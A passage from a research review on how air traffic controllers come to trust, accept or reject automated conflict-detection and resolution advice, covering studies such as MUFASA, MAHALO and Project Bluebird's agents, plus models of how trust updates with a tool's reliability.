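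Without that correction, three trends appeared. Controllers thought the tool predicted the outcome of their plans better with full automation. They thought it was better at predicting conflicts when traffic was low. They also found it more predictable when traffic was low, but only with full automation. The evidence that trust fell as traffic increased is therefore limited to trends in two of the four ratings.

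#### Did trust follow reliability or workload?

Willems and Heiney attribute the differences to the controllers, because the tool's algorithms were the same in every condition. They suggest that with less traffic, controllers had more time to explore the tool and came to see it more favourably. The controllers were also new to the tool, and during training some could hardly believe that software could predict conflicts.

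The same algorithms can perform differently in different traffic. With 20 aircraft instead of 15, the number of pairs of aircraft rises from 105 to 190. If the tool wrongly flagged the same share of pairs, it would give about 80% more false warnings. Controllers also changed each aircraft's speed more often when traffic was high, and every unexpected change makes earlier predictions less accurate. So the tool may really have been less predictable in heavy traffic.

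To find out why trust fell in heavy traffic, researchers would need to count the tool's correct and false warnings at each traffic level and compare them with the controllers' trust ratings. If the tool was equally accurate at every level, workload caused the fall in trust. If it was less accurate in heavy traffic, the controllers were showing good temporal specificity, meaning that their trust followed changes in the tool's reliability over time.

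The higher trust with full automation has a simpler explanation. The list in the limited version did not show which aircraft conflicted with which, so controllers could not easily check its warnings. They also could not use it to test a plan, and one of the four questions was about how well the tool predicted the outcome of their plans. Low ratings would therefore be reasonable.

Low trust may have reduced safety. Aircraft came too close 30 times in the simulation, more often with the automated tools than with paper strips, though such events lasted longer with the strips. Willems and Heiney suggest that some data controllers may have waited to see whether a predicted conflict would become real, or that the tool may have distracted them from helping the radar controller. Thirty events were too few for a statistical test, so both explanations are guesses.

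#### A recent experiment with students

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) also found higher trust with more automation. They gave 204 university students a simplified air traffic control task with 30 conflicts. Software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths for half the students, and resolved the conflicts itself for the other half. Both versions missed the same six conflicts, so both were 80% reliable in the usual sense.

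Students trusted the version that acted by itself much more than the version that only highlighted aircraft, by nearly one standard deviation. They may have been right to trust the highlighting version less. Both versions missed equally many conflicts, but the highlighting version also marked 18 pairs of aircraft that would pass close to each other without being in conflict. At most 57% of the pairs it highlighted were real conflicts.

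The students rated their trust, workload and fatigue from 1 to 10 every three minutes. When a student's trust was a point above their own average, they were 1.36 times more likely to deal with a conflict the software had missed. Griffiths and colleagues think rising trust may have reflected a better understanding of when the software would fail.

Workload could also explain it. When students' workload was a point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to deal with a missed conflict. The researchers analysed trust and workload in separate models, so high trust may partly have been a sign of low workload. This would fit Willems and Heiney's finding that controllers trusted their tool most when traffic was low.

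### When controllers trust a tool too much

An earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues had given the opposite result. When students' trust rose above their own average, they took longer to resolve the conflicts that automation had missed, especially if they were trusting people to begin with. The new experiment did not reproduce this, but in it, students whose software resolved conflicts by itself took about 12 seconds longer to deal with a missed one than students whose software only highlighted aircraft. At 500 knots, an aircraft covers more than 1.5 nautical miles in that time.

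The students had known the task for only a few hours and no real aircraft depended on them, so 12 seconds is a poor estimate for working controllers. But the delay fits the Swedish controllers' worry that they would have to take over from failed automation with a poor understanding of the traffic. Procter and Rouncefield note that UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their authorisation, and warn that controllers who only supervised software could lose some of their skills.

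In 2007, Allendoerfer and colleagues did not think American controllers relied too much on safety alerts, but thought they might as the software improved. A tool that is right nearly all the time gives controllers few chances to learn where it fails.

Losses of separation have also happened while a conflict detector was working properly. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain several such events over Sweden in 2011–2012. They suggest that time was part of the problem, because a controller who is examining flagged conflicts is not searching the rest of the traffic.

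In the base-rate example, if dismissing each false alert took five seconds, dismissing all 495 would take 41 minutes, during which the controller would not be looking for the five conflicts that the tool had missed. False alerts can therefore push a busy controller into relying on the absence of an alert as a sign that there is no conflict, even if the controller does not trust that sign much.

*Human-automation Collaboration Strategies* (Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues, 2015) tracked the eye movements of 12 experienced Swedish controllers during simulator competence checks. Some controllers looked at an alert and went straight to the tool's display of the flights' routes. Others found conflicts by scanning the radar picture and looked at the alert later. One controller examined a conflict on the route display but didn't look at another conflict shown there.

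Eye tracking cannot show whether a controller was wrong to ignore an alert. The tool was known to give false alerts, for instance when it failed to account for one of two aircraft flying too slowly to come into conflict with the other. Ignoring such an alert would be good calibration if the controller had recognised it as false, but a dangerous lapse if the controller had not noticed it.

### Trust without an independent measure of reliability

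Researchers can call trust well calibrated only if they know how good the tool is. For alerts, they can often find out by checking whether the aircraft would have come too close. Judging software that makes plans is much harder.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers judged AI agents by whether they identified the relevant aircraft and planned appropriately for them. They often thought the plans fell short of good controlling, and the researchers describe the controllers' trust as calibrated on this basis. But these judgments compare the agents with the controllers' own standards rather than with a separate measure of safety. A plan can keep aircraft safely apart and still look like poor controlling, for example by turning an aircraft that a controller would have left alone.

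## Why controllers reject advice that is safe

Most conflicts have more than one safe solution. If two aircraft are due to cross at right angles, the controller can turn either one behind the other, slow one down or move one to another level. A tool can therefore recommend a safe solution that the controller would not have chosen. Controllers may also object if the tool gives no reason for its choice, or if it carries out the solution unless they intervene. More accurate software would not remove any of these objections.

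### The MUFASA experiment

Conformance is how closely a tool's solution matches the one the controller would have chosen. Researchers had long suspected that poor conformance led controllers to reject software that solves conflicts. They could not test this properly because nobody could build software that solved conflicts exactly as a particular controller would.

MUFASA, a European research project, avoided the problem by recording controllers' solutions and later replaying them as if they were automated advice, as Westin (2017) describes in *Strategic Conformance*. The project used no conflict-solving software.

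The participants were 16 controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland, three of them trainees near the end of their on-the-job training. In the first week, each participant worked through 16 two-minute traffic scenarios without advice. The researchers had made these from four basic scenarios, rotating the map and renaming the waypoints to get four versions of each. Every scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft and other traffic to distract the controller. All the aircraft stayed at the same level, so controllers could change only heading and speed.

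Over the next two weeks, the researchers sorted the solutions by which aircraft the controller had moved, whether by heading or speed, and in which direction. They then prepared two kinds of advisory for each controller. Conformal advisories repeated the controller's own solution to the conflict. Nonconformal advisories repeated a colleague's solution, which also worked but differed in the choice of aircraft or the type and direction of the change.

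In the final week, the controllers faced the same conflicts again, with what they believed was an automated adviser. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. The researchers told them that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised any of the advice as their own.

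Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues' (p = .005). They also agreed more with their own solutions and responded to them about a second faster.

The amount of traffic mattered nearly as much. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. But in the FAA simulation by Willems and Heiney, trust in the tool tended to fall when traffic was heavy, so acceptance and trust may move in opposite directions. A busy controller may accept advice because there is no time to look for something better, without trusting the tool any more than before.

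### Why rejecting one's own solution is informative

Controllers rejected 64 (25%) of the 256 advisories that were based on their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, reports 61 rejections.

Controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions and 25% of their own. A controller might reject a colleague's solution simply because it is different, but that reason should not apply to the controller's own solution, so it probably explains less than half of the 43% rejection rate.

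Controllers may reject safe advice because they are biased against automation. If they reject it merely because they think a machine produced it, they have low trust in automation generally, though a questionnaire about the tool might record this as distrust of that particular tool.

Controllers may also reject a solution they used before because they solve the same conflict differently on different days. Another possible reason is that the display did not make clear why the advice was sensible.

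The replays were also imperfect. Westin, Borst and Hilburn report in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that some of the conformal advisories were exact copies, while others were averages of the solutions a controller had used across repetitions. An average might not closely resemble any of those solutions.

### Are controllers consistent?

In this 2015 follow-up, the researchers tested all three explanations with 14 Swedish participants. Nine were trainees just starting on-the-job training, and only five were experienced controllers. The method was much the same as before, with one right-angle conflict repeated four times.

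After choosing which aircraft to move, seven of the 14 participants usually turned it behind the other one, and four usually turned it in front. The remaining three, all trainees, did each twice.

This is weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem. Someone who decided each of the four conflicts by coin toss would have a 62.5% chance of making the same choice at least three times. About nine of the 14 participants would therefore look consistent by chance alone, and 11 did.

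Participants were less consistent in the details. For example, only three regularly turned the same aircraft to the right. MUFASA had used such details to define conformance. A controller who always sent one aircraft behind the other, but varied which one, could have received their own earlier solution and thought it turned the wrong aircraft.

Westin and colleagues conclude that this variability could explain why controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions. This is the most plausible of the three explanations, but they did not test it directly. A direct test would check whether the controllers who varied most in the first week of MUFASA also rejected their own solutions most often in the last week.

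### Bias against an automated source

Westin reviews laboratory studies in which people began with higher expectations of an automated adviser than of a human one, but lost more trust in the automated adviser after an error. These results do not suggest a simple bias against machines. However, most of the participants were novices, and an expert may be less inclined to see a machine as more knowledgeable.

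The five experienced Swedish controllers received the same kinds of advice in two sessions. The researchers told them that an air traffic controller had made the advisories in one session and that automation had generated them in the other. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so the stated source could account for at most one rejection.

Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Timing may also have contributed to the high acceptance. The advice appeared 20 seconds into the scenario, whereas without advice these controllers had first acted on the conflict after 53 seconds on average. Many had probably not yet formed a plan that the advice could contradict.

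When asked to compare the two sources directly, the controllers slightly preferred the human one. They thought its solutions were a little safer and more like their own, although there was no real difference between the solutions. But two of the five gave neutral answers to every question, and on a separate questionnaire the controllers reported high trust in both sources. With only five controllers and one rejection, the experiment cannot show whether bias against automation contributed to the rejections in MUFASA.

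### Display format and the nine trainees

The experiment with nine trainees tested the third explanation, that controllers reject advice when they cannot see the reasons for it. Westin gives a fuller account of it.

Both displays used the Solution Space Diagram, which draws a ring around an aircraft and colours the headings that would lead to a conflict. The simpler version showed only the headings available at the aircraft's current speed. The more transparent version showed every available speed at once, so the conflict zones appeared as triangles and it was easier to tell which aircraft caused each one.

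Trainees accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each display, even though they said the triangles helped them understand why the system had suggested a solution. They also found the display with the triangles more cluttered.

Neither display explained why the software recommended one safe turn over another. The triangles showed only which solutions were possible. The simpler display was also fairly transparent, so we can learn little from the experiment about what would happen with a tool that hid its reasoning completely.

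Conformance made only a small difference. Trainees accepted 14 of the 18 advisories (78%) that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 (67%) that did not. Acceptance was also higher for matching advice in MUFASA, but the difference here was not statistically significant. It may have been small because trainees have less settled styles for a tool to match. The researchers had also recorded those styles with the simpler display, so the "conformal" advice may have been a poorer match for what trainees wanted to do once they could see the triangles.

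### Personalised and transparent advice in MAHALO

MAHALO, a later European project with several of the same researchers, tried to personalise advice with machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues published its results in 2022 in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the data from 32, which makes this the largest of the conformance experiments.

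Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, the same controllers received three kinds of advice:

- personal advice, based on the controller's own solutions
- group advice, from a model trained on many controllers' solutions
- optimised advice, from a model that aimed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes and ignored controllers' preferences

There were also three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only the suggested heading. The middle level added the Solution Space Diagram, and the highest also included a written explanation with the software's target distance between the aircraft.

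The personal advice was less tailored to each controller than planned because the researchers did not have enough data to train a reliable model of each one. Instead, they derived the advice themselves from patterns in each controller's solutions. They had only six solutions per controller for each scenario, and most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much.

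Controllers in each country then worked through two scenarios, A and B. The table shows which advice they agreed with most and which they thought was most like their own solutions.

| Simulation | Distance the optimised advice aimed for | Highest agreement | Most like own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised | Optimised |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | Depended on the display | No clear difference |
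| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group | Personal and group |

Personalisation appeared to help in Sweden and fail in Italy, but in Italy's scenario A the personalised advice had apparently not captured what the controllers wanted. They thought the optimised advice was more like their own solutions than the personalised advice was, even though the researchers had based the personalised advice on those solutions.

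In the three scenarios with a clear difference in agreement, controllers agreed most with the advice they considered most like their own. This is only moderate evidence that conformance matters, because controllers gave both ratings at the same time, and someone who likes a solution may believe they would have thought of it.

The distance between aircraft seems to have been important to controllers. They usually add a margin to the legal minimum of five nautical miles, and its size varies from person to person. The researchers split the controllers into two groups by how close their usual distance was to the optimised advice. The closer group generally responded better. In Italy's scenario B, with the full explanation, the closer group typically left the planned distance unchanged, while the other group changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

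Some of these group differences are probably due to chance. The researchers report 11 significant differences out of 84 possible comparisons (seven measures, three displays and four combinations of country and scenario), and about four would be significant by chance alone.

#### When an explanation lowers agreement

Transparency had no overall effect on how controllers responded. In Italy's scenario B, more transparent displays increased agreement with the group advice but reduced agreement with the personal and optimised advice.

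The researchers suggest that the explanation made disagreements easier to notice. Suppose a controller likes to keep aircraft seven nautical miles apart. An arrow showing a 20-degree turn may look reasonable, but reading that the turn will leave 10.5 nautical miles between the aircraft makes it clear that one will fly further out of its way than the controller thinks necessary.

This kind of rejection could mean that the controller's trust is well calibrated, because the reason for it is true of the advice, although a designer who wants controllers to accept more advice might count it as a failure. The researchers conclude that transparency should aim to help controllers decide whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding does not necessarily increase acceptance.

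Conformance also risks leading controllers to accept poor advice. Westin warns that personalised systems can increase trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform. A tool that copies a controller's habits would copy the bad ones too, and that controller might be less likely than others to notice them.

### Agents that controllers can follow but do not trust

Each MUFASA and MAHALO advisory dealt with a single conflict. An agent that runs a whole sector gives controllers much more to judge, including whether it plans ahead and whether it leaves aircraft alone when nothing is wrong.

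Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has built two such agents. Hawk follows rules its developers drew from training materials and interviews with controllers. Falcon searches for the most efficient safe plan for all the aircraft together. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes sessions in which controllers watched both agents handle simulated traffic and commented aloud.

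The display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to a decision and showed Falcon's full plans as lines on the map. Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance, so controllers had to infer its intentions from its past actions.

Controllers could use this information to diagnose mistakes. At one point, Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a threat to the one ahead. The controllers saw that it was catching up at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes, and said the other aircraft "was never really relevant traffic". Hawk also kept another aircraft on an assigned heading when a competent controller would have let it return to its own route, which the controllers called "over controlling".

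In both cases, controllers could see what the agent was doing and thought it was doing the job badly. Falcon's plans were harder to follow because they covered so many aircraft at once. One controller described gradually losing trust when an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, saying "you become a lot more negative".

The findings are preliminary and qualitative. The researchers did not measure trust or compare these displays with simpler ones, so they cannot say how much transparency changed controllers' opinions. Watching an agent is also different from sharing a sector with it. Still, the controllers gave specific professional reasons for their distrust, which acceptance rates cannot show.

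#### What instructors mean by safe

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports a formal assessment of the same agents, which suggests that "safe" can mean two different things. Instructors from NATS graded Hawk and Falcon on exercises adapted from the course for new controllers. Each agent handled three half-hour runs in January 2025. Hawk failed in all four areas assessed (safety, controlling, planning and coordination), and Falcon passed only in coordination.

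Neither agent let any aircraft get too close, but both failed on safety. Trainees learn that they must ensure separation, which means issuing clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. If an agent lets two aircraft converge because it intends to turn one of them in two minutes, they are still legally separated, but they could collide if the radio failed before the agent gave that instruction.

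Some advice that looks safe to researchers may therefore look unsafe to controllers. Researchers who count a solution as safe because the aircraft stayed at least five nautical miles apart could mistake a controller's well-founded safety objection for a difference in style. This is less of a concern for MUFASA, where controllers had produced the rejected solutions, but it matters for any study that uses advice from an algorithm.

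The developers changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and to position aircraft in advance. When instructors tested it again in August 2025, it passed in controlling, planning and coordination but still failed on safety.

The instructors' judgements reflected more than personal taste. In a separate exercise, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed as closely on the agents' runs as on the trainees' runs. However, they all taught at the same college, so their agreement may partly reflect a local idea of good controlling.

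#### Agent Mallard

The design of Agent Mallard, Bluebird's third agent, addresses both complaints. Kent and colleagues argue that solutions from optimising software can look "erratic or robotic" to controllers, who expect tidy headings and familiar manoeuvres. Mallard instead chooses from a ranked list of strategies that controllers already use. For two aircraft approaching head-on at the same level, it first tries moving both to parallel lanes, then a descent, then a climb. It uses the first complete plan that passes its safety checks, even if another would be slightly shorter.

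Mallard also checks what would happen if communication failed and nobody issued an instruction for 15 minutes. This is close to the instructors' idea of ensuring separation.

In early walkthroughs, UK controllers said Mallard's logic broadly resembled their own reasoning. But the researchers had chosen the scenarios, and instructors had not yet done a full assessment when the researchers published their account in January 2026. Mallard matches the habits of controllers in general, so an individual controller could still prefer a climb where it selects a descent.

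### The point at which acceptance turns into rejection

A controller might like an agent's solutions and still not want the agent to issue them. In *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier looked for the "tipping point" at which controllers stop accepting more automation, and found that it came where the software took the decision away from the controller.

Trust and job satisfaction together explained only 4–7% of the differences in controllers' willingness to accept more automation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.26. A controller's refusal to use a tool is therefore poor evidence that they distrust it.

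In *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) interviewed 20 controllers at one European organisation to find out what else mattered. Radar work and solving conflicts made up 38.5% of the answers about which parts of the job were most motivating. The most common complaint was having no traffic. Controllers wanted automation to take over boring, standardised tasks and leave them the challenging ones.

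All 20 also said that automation could not do the core tasks of the job better than a human. The researchers admit that this question was leading, and the answers are from 2011, when the software controllers had seen was much less capable.

A controller may also reject good advice because it takes too many clicks to use. Poor user-friendliness accounted for 45.1% of the negative features the controllers named in existing tools, while quality problems, such as inaccuracy and false alarms, accounted for 19.4%.

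### Expert judgement or defence of the role

These findings may mean that controllers reject safe advice because they are experts and can see that it is poor. Alternatively, they may reject it because solving conflicts is the part of the job they value, or because they will have to answer for the result.

Controllers' expert judgement explains well which advice they reject. In MUFASA, controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', though they thought a machine had produced both. In MAHALO, they responded better to advice that kept aircraft about as far apart as they liked. The NATS instructors gave Hawk higher grades when its controlling improved. They would have had little reason to do this if they had only wanted to keep machines out of the job. But they were grading a prototype in an exercise, so a pass did not threaten anyone's role.

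The tipping point fits the second reading better, because it concerns who decides rather than how good the decision is. But Bekier found the same tipping point among people who were not controllers and had no professional role to defend, so self-interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may dislike giving up decisions in any task they feel responsible for.

Experience with automation might even strengthen this reluctance. *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* reports an experiment in which 40 people learned to use an air traffic control program and then worked with and without automation. After working with automation, they were less willing to accept higher levels of it.

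Concern about responsibility is also different from self-interest. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) treats controllers' trust in the institution that holds them accountable as an influence on their actions, alongside their trust in colleagues and tools. Even a controller who would be happy to see conflict-solving automated could refuse advice until the rules are clearer, because of the uncertainty over liability that IFATCA raised.

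MUFASA included a comparison that might have helped decide between the two readings. In some runs, the software carried out its advice only if the controller accepted it. In others, it did so after 15 seconds unless the controller rejected it. Acceptance did not differ between the two, which seems to count against the idea that controllers were defending their authority. But the two versions looked identical until the time ran out, and controllers usually answered within about six seconds, so they may hardly have noticed the difference.

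Expert judgement probably accounts for most rejections of individual advisories, while role and responsibility matter more when controllers decide how much authority to give a tool. A better experiment would keep the advice the same and vary who issues the clearance and who is accountable for it. If controllers objected only to the quality of the advice, their acceptance would not change. If acceptance fell when the software issued the clearances but recovered when controllers were no longer accountable for them, responsibility would be the more likely reason. If acceptance stayed low without that accountability, controllers would seem to be protecting their role.

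## How training and use change trust in a new tool

In most of the experiments on advice, controllers judged a tool they had just started using. Their trust in it might have been different after six months of using it at work, and some of that trust had probably formed before they saw the tool.

### Before first use

People have expectations about a tool's reliability even when they know nothing about it. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each ship, the students found out whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In two experiments, the researchers told the students nothing about the adviser's reliability, and the groups' average estimates started between 58%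 and 78%. In the third, they said it had been right 90% of the time, and the averages started between 77% and 84%.

These starting points come from a model fitted to the students' answers, and the groups were in different experiments, so the comparison is rough. The briefing seems to have raised the students' expectations, but they apparently didn't believe it completely.

A tool's source may affect trust as much as its performance figures. According to Westin and colleagues, Madhavan and Wiegmann concluded that people initially decide how much to depend on an adviser based on whether it is a human or a machine and whether it seems to be an expert or a novice. A controller would probably expect more of a conflict detector that a neighbouring centre has used for years than of a supplier's prototype.

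A precise reliability figure can also lead people to use a tool badly. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) cites a 2002 experiment by Wiegmann in which some people agreed with an aid about as often as it was supposed to be right, for example on 80% of trials. If there are two possible answers and a person picks at random which advice to reject, that strategy is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Always agreeing would be right 80% of the time. To do better than that, a person has to know which advice to reject, so a briefing needs to cover when the tool fails as well as how often.

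Few researchers have studied initial trust among controllers. Pushparaj, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the emotional and cognitive components of initial trust formation*, divide it into emotional and cognitive parts. The distinction could matter in practice because accuracy figures may do little to change a controller's first reaction to a tool if that reaction is mostly unease.

*A Quantum-Inspired Model for Human-Automation Trust in Air Traffic Control* (Pushparaj, Ayeni and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, looked for the two parts in brain scans of two former controllers and two students. Each participant watched five scenarios in which two aircraft might come into conflict, then accepted or rejected an advisory they thought came from a real tool.

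The researchers argue that trust and distrust may be partly opposites and partly independent, and they use notation from quantum mechanics to represent both possibilities at once. The idea is plausible, since Scharowski and colleagues also found separate trust and distrust factors in answers to the Jian scale. But it doesn't need quantum notation, and an experiment with four people is too small to establish it. Because all the advice was accurate, the experiment also could not show how a controller's first impression changes when a tool makes a mistake.

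### Learning from outcomes

Once controllers start using a tool, they can learn from its results. A simple rule describes one way they might do this:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (outcome − old estimate)

The estimate is how often the controller expects the tool to be right. The outcome is 1 if the tool was right and 0 if it was wrong. The 0.1 is the learning rate, which sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate.

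Suppose the estimate is 0.90 and the tool makes an error. The new estimate is 0.90 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.90), or 0.81. A correct result then raises it only to 0.829. After six correct results it is 0.899, so the controller needs seven to get back to 0.90.

The rule treats errors and successes in the same way, but when the estimate is 0.90, an error moves it nine times as far as a success does because the error is further from what was expected. At 0.50, they would move it equally. This offers another possible explanation for why failures changed trust more than successes did in the memory experiment with an automated adviser. People may have reacted more to failures because they expected the adviser to be right, rather than because they are especially sensitive to failure.

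Under this rule, a controller's opinion of a tool would keep changing even if the tool did not. If the tool were right 90% of the time, a controller's estimate of its accuracy would have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. Two controllers could therefore disagree about the same tool because it had recently made more errors for one of them.

First expectations also fade faster under this rule than under a running count. In the earlier example, two controllers who counted every alert equally were still 4 points apart after 40 alerts. With a learning rate of 0.1, they would be less than half a point apart on average, because their prior expectations and the early alerts would have almost no influence left.

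#### How well the rule fits

Strickland and colleagues compared this rule with seven other models, including a running count and a model with no learning at all. The running count did poorly because students reacted much more strongly to the latest outcome than it allows. The simple rule did fairly well, but a version with two learning speeds did best overall, coming first in seven of the eight groups.

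In the two-speed model, a person updates one estimate slowly and another quickly. They normally rely on the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that the tool has changed. The average learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 for the slow estimate and from 0.11 to 0.44 for the fast one, so the example's rate of 0.1 falls between the two ranges.

The table compares the two models for a person who starts at 90% and sees two errors, then a correct result. The two-speed columns use one group's average values: rates of 0.03 and 0.35, and a switch when the estimates differ by more than 31 percentage points.

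| | Simple rule | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Two-speed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| First error | 81% | 87% | 59% | 87% |
| Second error | 73% | 85% | 38% | 38% |
| Correct result | 76% | 85% | 60% | 85% |

In the two-speed model, one error makes little difference to the judgement, a second makes it collapse, and a single success then restores most of it. People's actual answers were less regular and varied widely between individuals, which the averages don't show.

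For 83% of the students, one of the models fitted clearly better than the rest. Among these students, the simple or two-speed rule fitted best for 26% to 61%, depending on the group. Another 9% to 37% seemed to keep their estimate until the evidence against it had built up, and then changed it in one step. Between 7% and 47% showed no sign of learning, perhaps because they weren't trying.

Strickland and colleagues suggest that experts may be more like the people who changed their estimate in steps, because experts are confident in their view of a tool and have other things to attend to. If so, a controller who had used a conflict detector for years might be slow to notice that a software update had made it slightly worse.

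These results may not apply directly to controllers, for two reasons. The students estimated reliability, which is only one part of trust. The adviser's errors were also unrelated to the type of ship, so the students had no pattern to find. Controllers, however, learn that a tool is good with level traffic and poor with climbing traffic. The rule would need a separate estimate for each situation to describe that, and controllers would learn slowly about the rare ones.

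### When the outcome is hidden

The rule only works if people find out whether the tool was right, and controllers often don't. If a tool warns of a conflict and the controller turns one of the aircraft, nobody will know whether the two would have come too close.

Controllers who stop looking at a tool stop learning about it. Woroch and colleagues point out that people who lose trust in automation may switch it off, which leaves them no chance to see it work well. A controller could therefore keep distrusting a tool for years after the developers had fixed the original fault.

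Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, studied how people respond to changes in reliability without such feedback. They analysed data from 80 online participants. Each participant judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 pictures, the aid improved from 50% to 100% reliable for half the participants and declined from 100% to 50% for the others. Participants rated their trust after every ten pictures.

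Trust did not change significantly in either group. The researchers measured dependence as how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from theirs. Dependence tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it declined. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was (p < .001). Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change separately from trust. Hunt reached a similar conclusion from the simulation of arrivals into Atlanta.

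Strickland's students received feedback after every decision and changed their estimates. Holland's participants apparently received none, so it isn't surprising that their trust stayed level. Their dependence still followed the aid's reliability, which is harder to explain.

People may follow an aid more often when it is more reliable without noticing any change in it. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong. If the aid is right only half the time, someone whose first answer is right 75% of the time is right in three-quarters of the disagreements. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they would accept the better aid's answer more often when it disagrees with them, even if their opinion of the aid never changed.

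A log of how often controllers follow a tool's advice could mislead researchers in the same way. If controllers follow more advice after an update, they may trust the tool more, or the tool may now disagree with them mainly when they are unsure.

### Teaching people when a tool fails

Controllers can be slow to learn a tool's weaknesses from experience, or can draw the wrong conclusions, so trainers could tell them where the tool is weak. This might discourage controllers from using the tool at all.

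Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, had air traffic controllers look for conflicts in a simulation with the help of an automated tool. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in Free Flight scenarios, where some aircraft departed from their flight plans. To test the effect of a warning, Masalonis told one group before the experiment that the tool would do worse in those scenarios.

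The controllers who had heard the warning appropriately trusted the tool less in Free Flight. But they were more likely to say that, in general, they accepted its judgements without question, which was usually the right thing to do. Perhaps knowing where the tool failed made them feel safe not checking it elsewhere.

The warning did not improve their overall performance. They detected more of the real conflicts but also reported more that weren't there. The warning made them more willing to call something a conflict, but no better at telling which ones were real. That might still be worthwhile in a control room, because missing a conflict is much worse than checking a harmless pair of aircraft.

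Controllers who trusted the tool more also accepted its judgements more readily, but only if they had not heard the warning. Controllers who know when a tool works may rely more on that knowledge and less on their general feeling about it.

#### The FAA's experiment on traffic-flow tools

Woroch and colleagues ran a similar experiment on traffic flow management, the work of planning routes so that sectors don't become overloaded. Their participants were 16 volunteers from an FAA research centre who had never done this work.

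In each scenario, bad weather blocked the planned route of five flights. Participants had four minutes to choose a new route for each, using scores that combined weather, congestion and delay. In most scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three. Its suggestions were usually among the best available in the reliable scenarios and never included the best route in the unreliable ones. Participants also had to monitor traffic levels and answer messages, and the researchers varied the number of these tasks.

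The tool had two algorithms, one reliable for eastbound flights and the other for westbound flights. Half the participants saw three extra slides explaining this and kept a reference card.

The two groups did equally well when the workload was low, but the trained group chose better routes when it was high (p = .010), presumably because they knew when they could save time by taking the tool's suggestion. They also said they relied on the tool more when it was reliable, while the untrained group relied on it about equally throughout. The table shows some of the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 10.

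| Rating | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's performance in unreliable scenarios | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Tool's performance in reliable scenarios | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Tool's performance overall | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Trust in the tool overall | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Likelihood of using a suggested route | 6.6 | 4.8 |

As in Masalonis's experiment, learning about the tool's weakness did not lower people's overall trust in it. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = .092), and with eight people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to three points.

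The slides may also have raised the ratings by saying that the developers had consulted airline dispatchers and controllers who handled the flights in question, since information about a tool's origins can raise expectations. But that would not explain why the trained group's ratings followed the tool's reliability so closely.

The untrained group's results suggest that using a tool may not be enough to learn when it is reliable. After every scenario, these participants saw the score of every route, including the ones the tool had recommended, yet they still hardly distinguished between the reliable and unreliable scenarios. The tool's reliability depended on the combination of algorithm and direction, and eight scenarios were not enough for them to work this out.

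In a follow-up reported in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, Woroch and Zingale (2019) tested whether people needed to practise during the training. They compared eight new volunteers who only read the slides with eight people from the first experiment who had tried each function as they learned about it. Hands-on training improved scores in the first practice scenario but made no clear difference after that.

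Woroch and Zingale argue that even this brief advantage could matter, because people whose first experience of a tool is bad may give up on it. Their volunteers could not switch the tool off, so the experiment could not test this. The learning rule suggests that the effect of a bad start would soon fade for people who kept using a tool, but those who stopped would have no later experience to offset it.

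### Trust over a 16-week course

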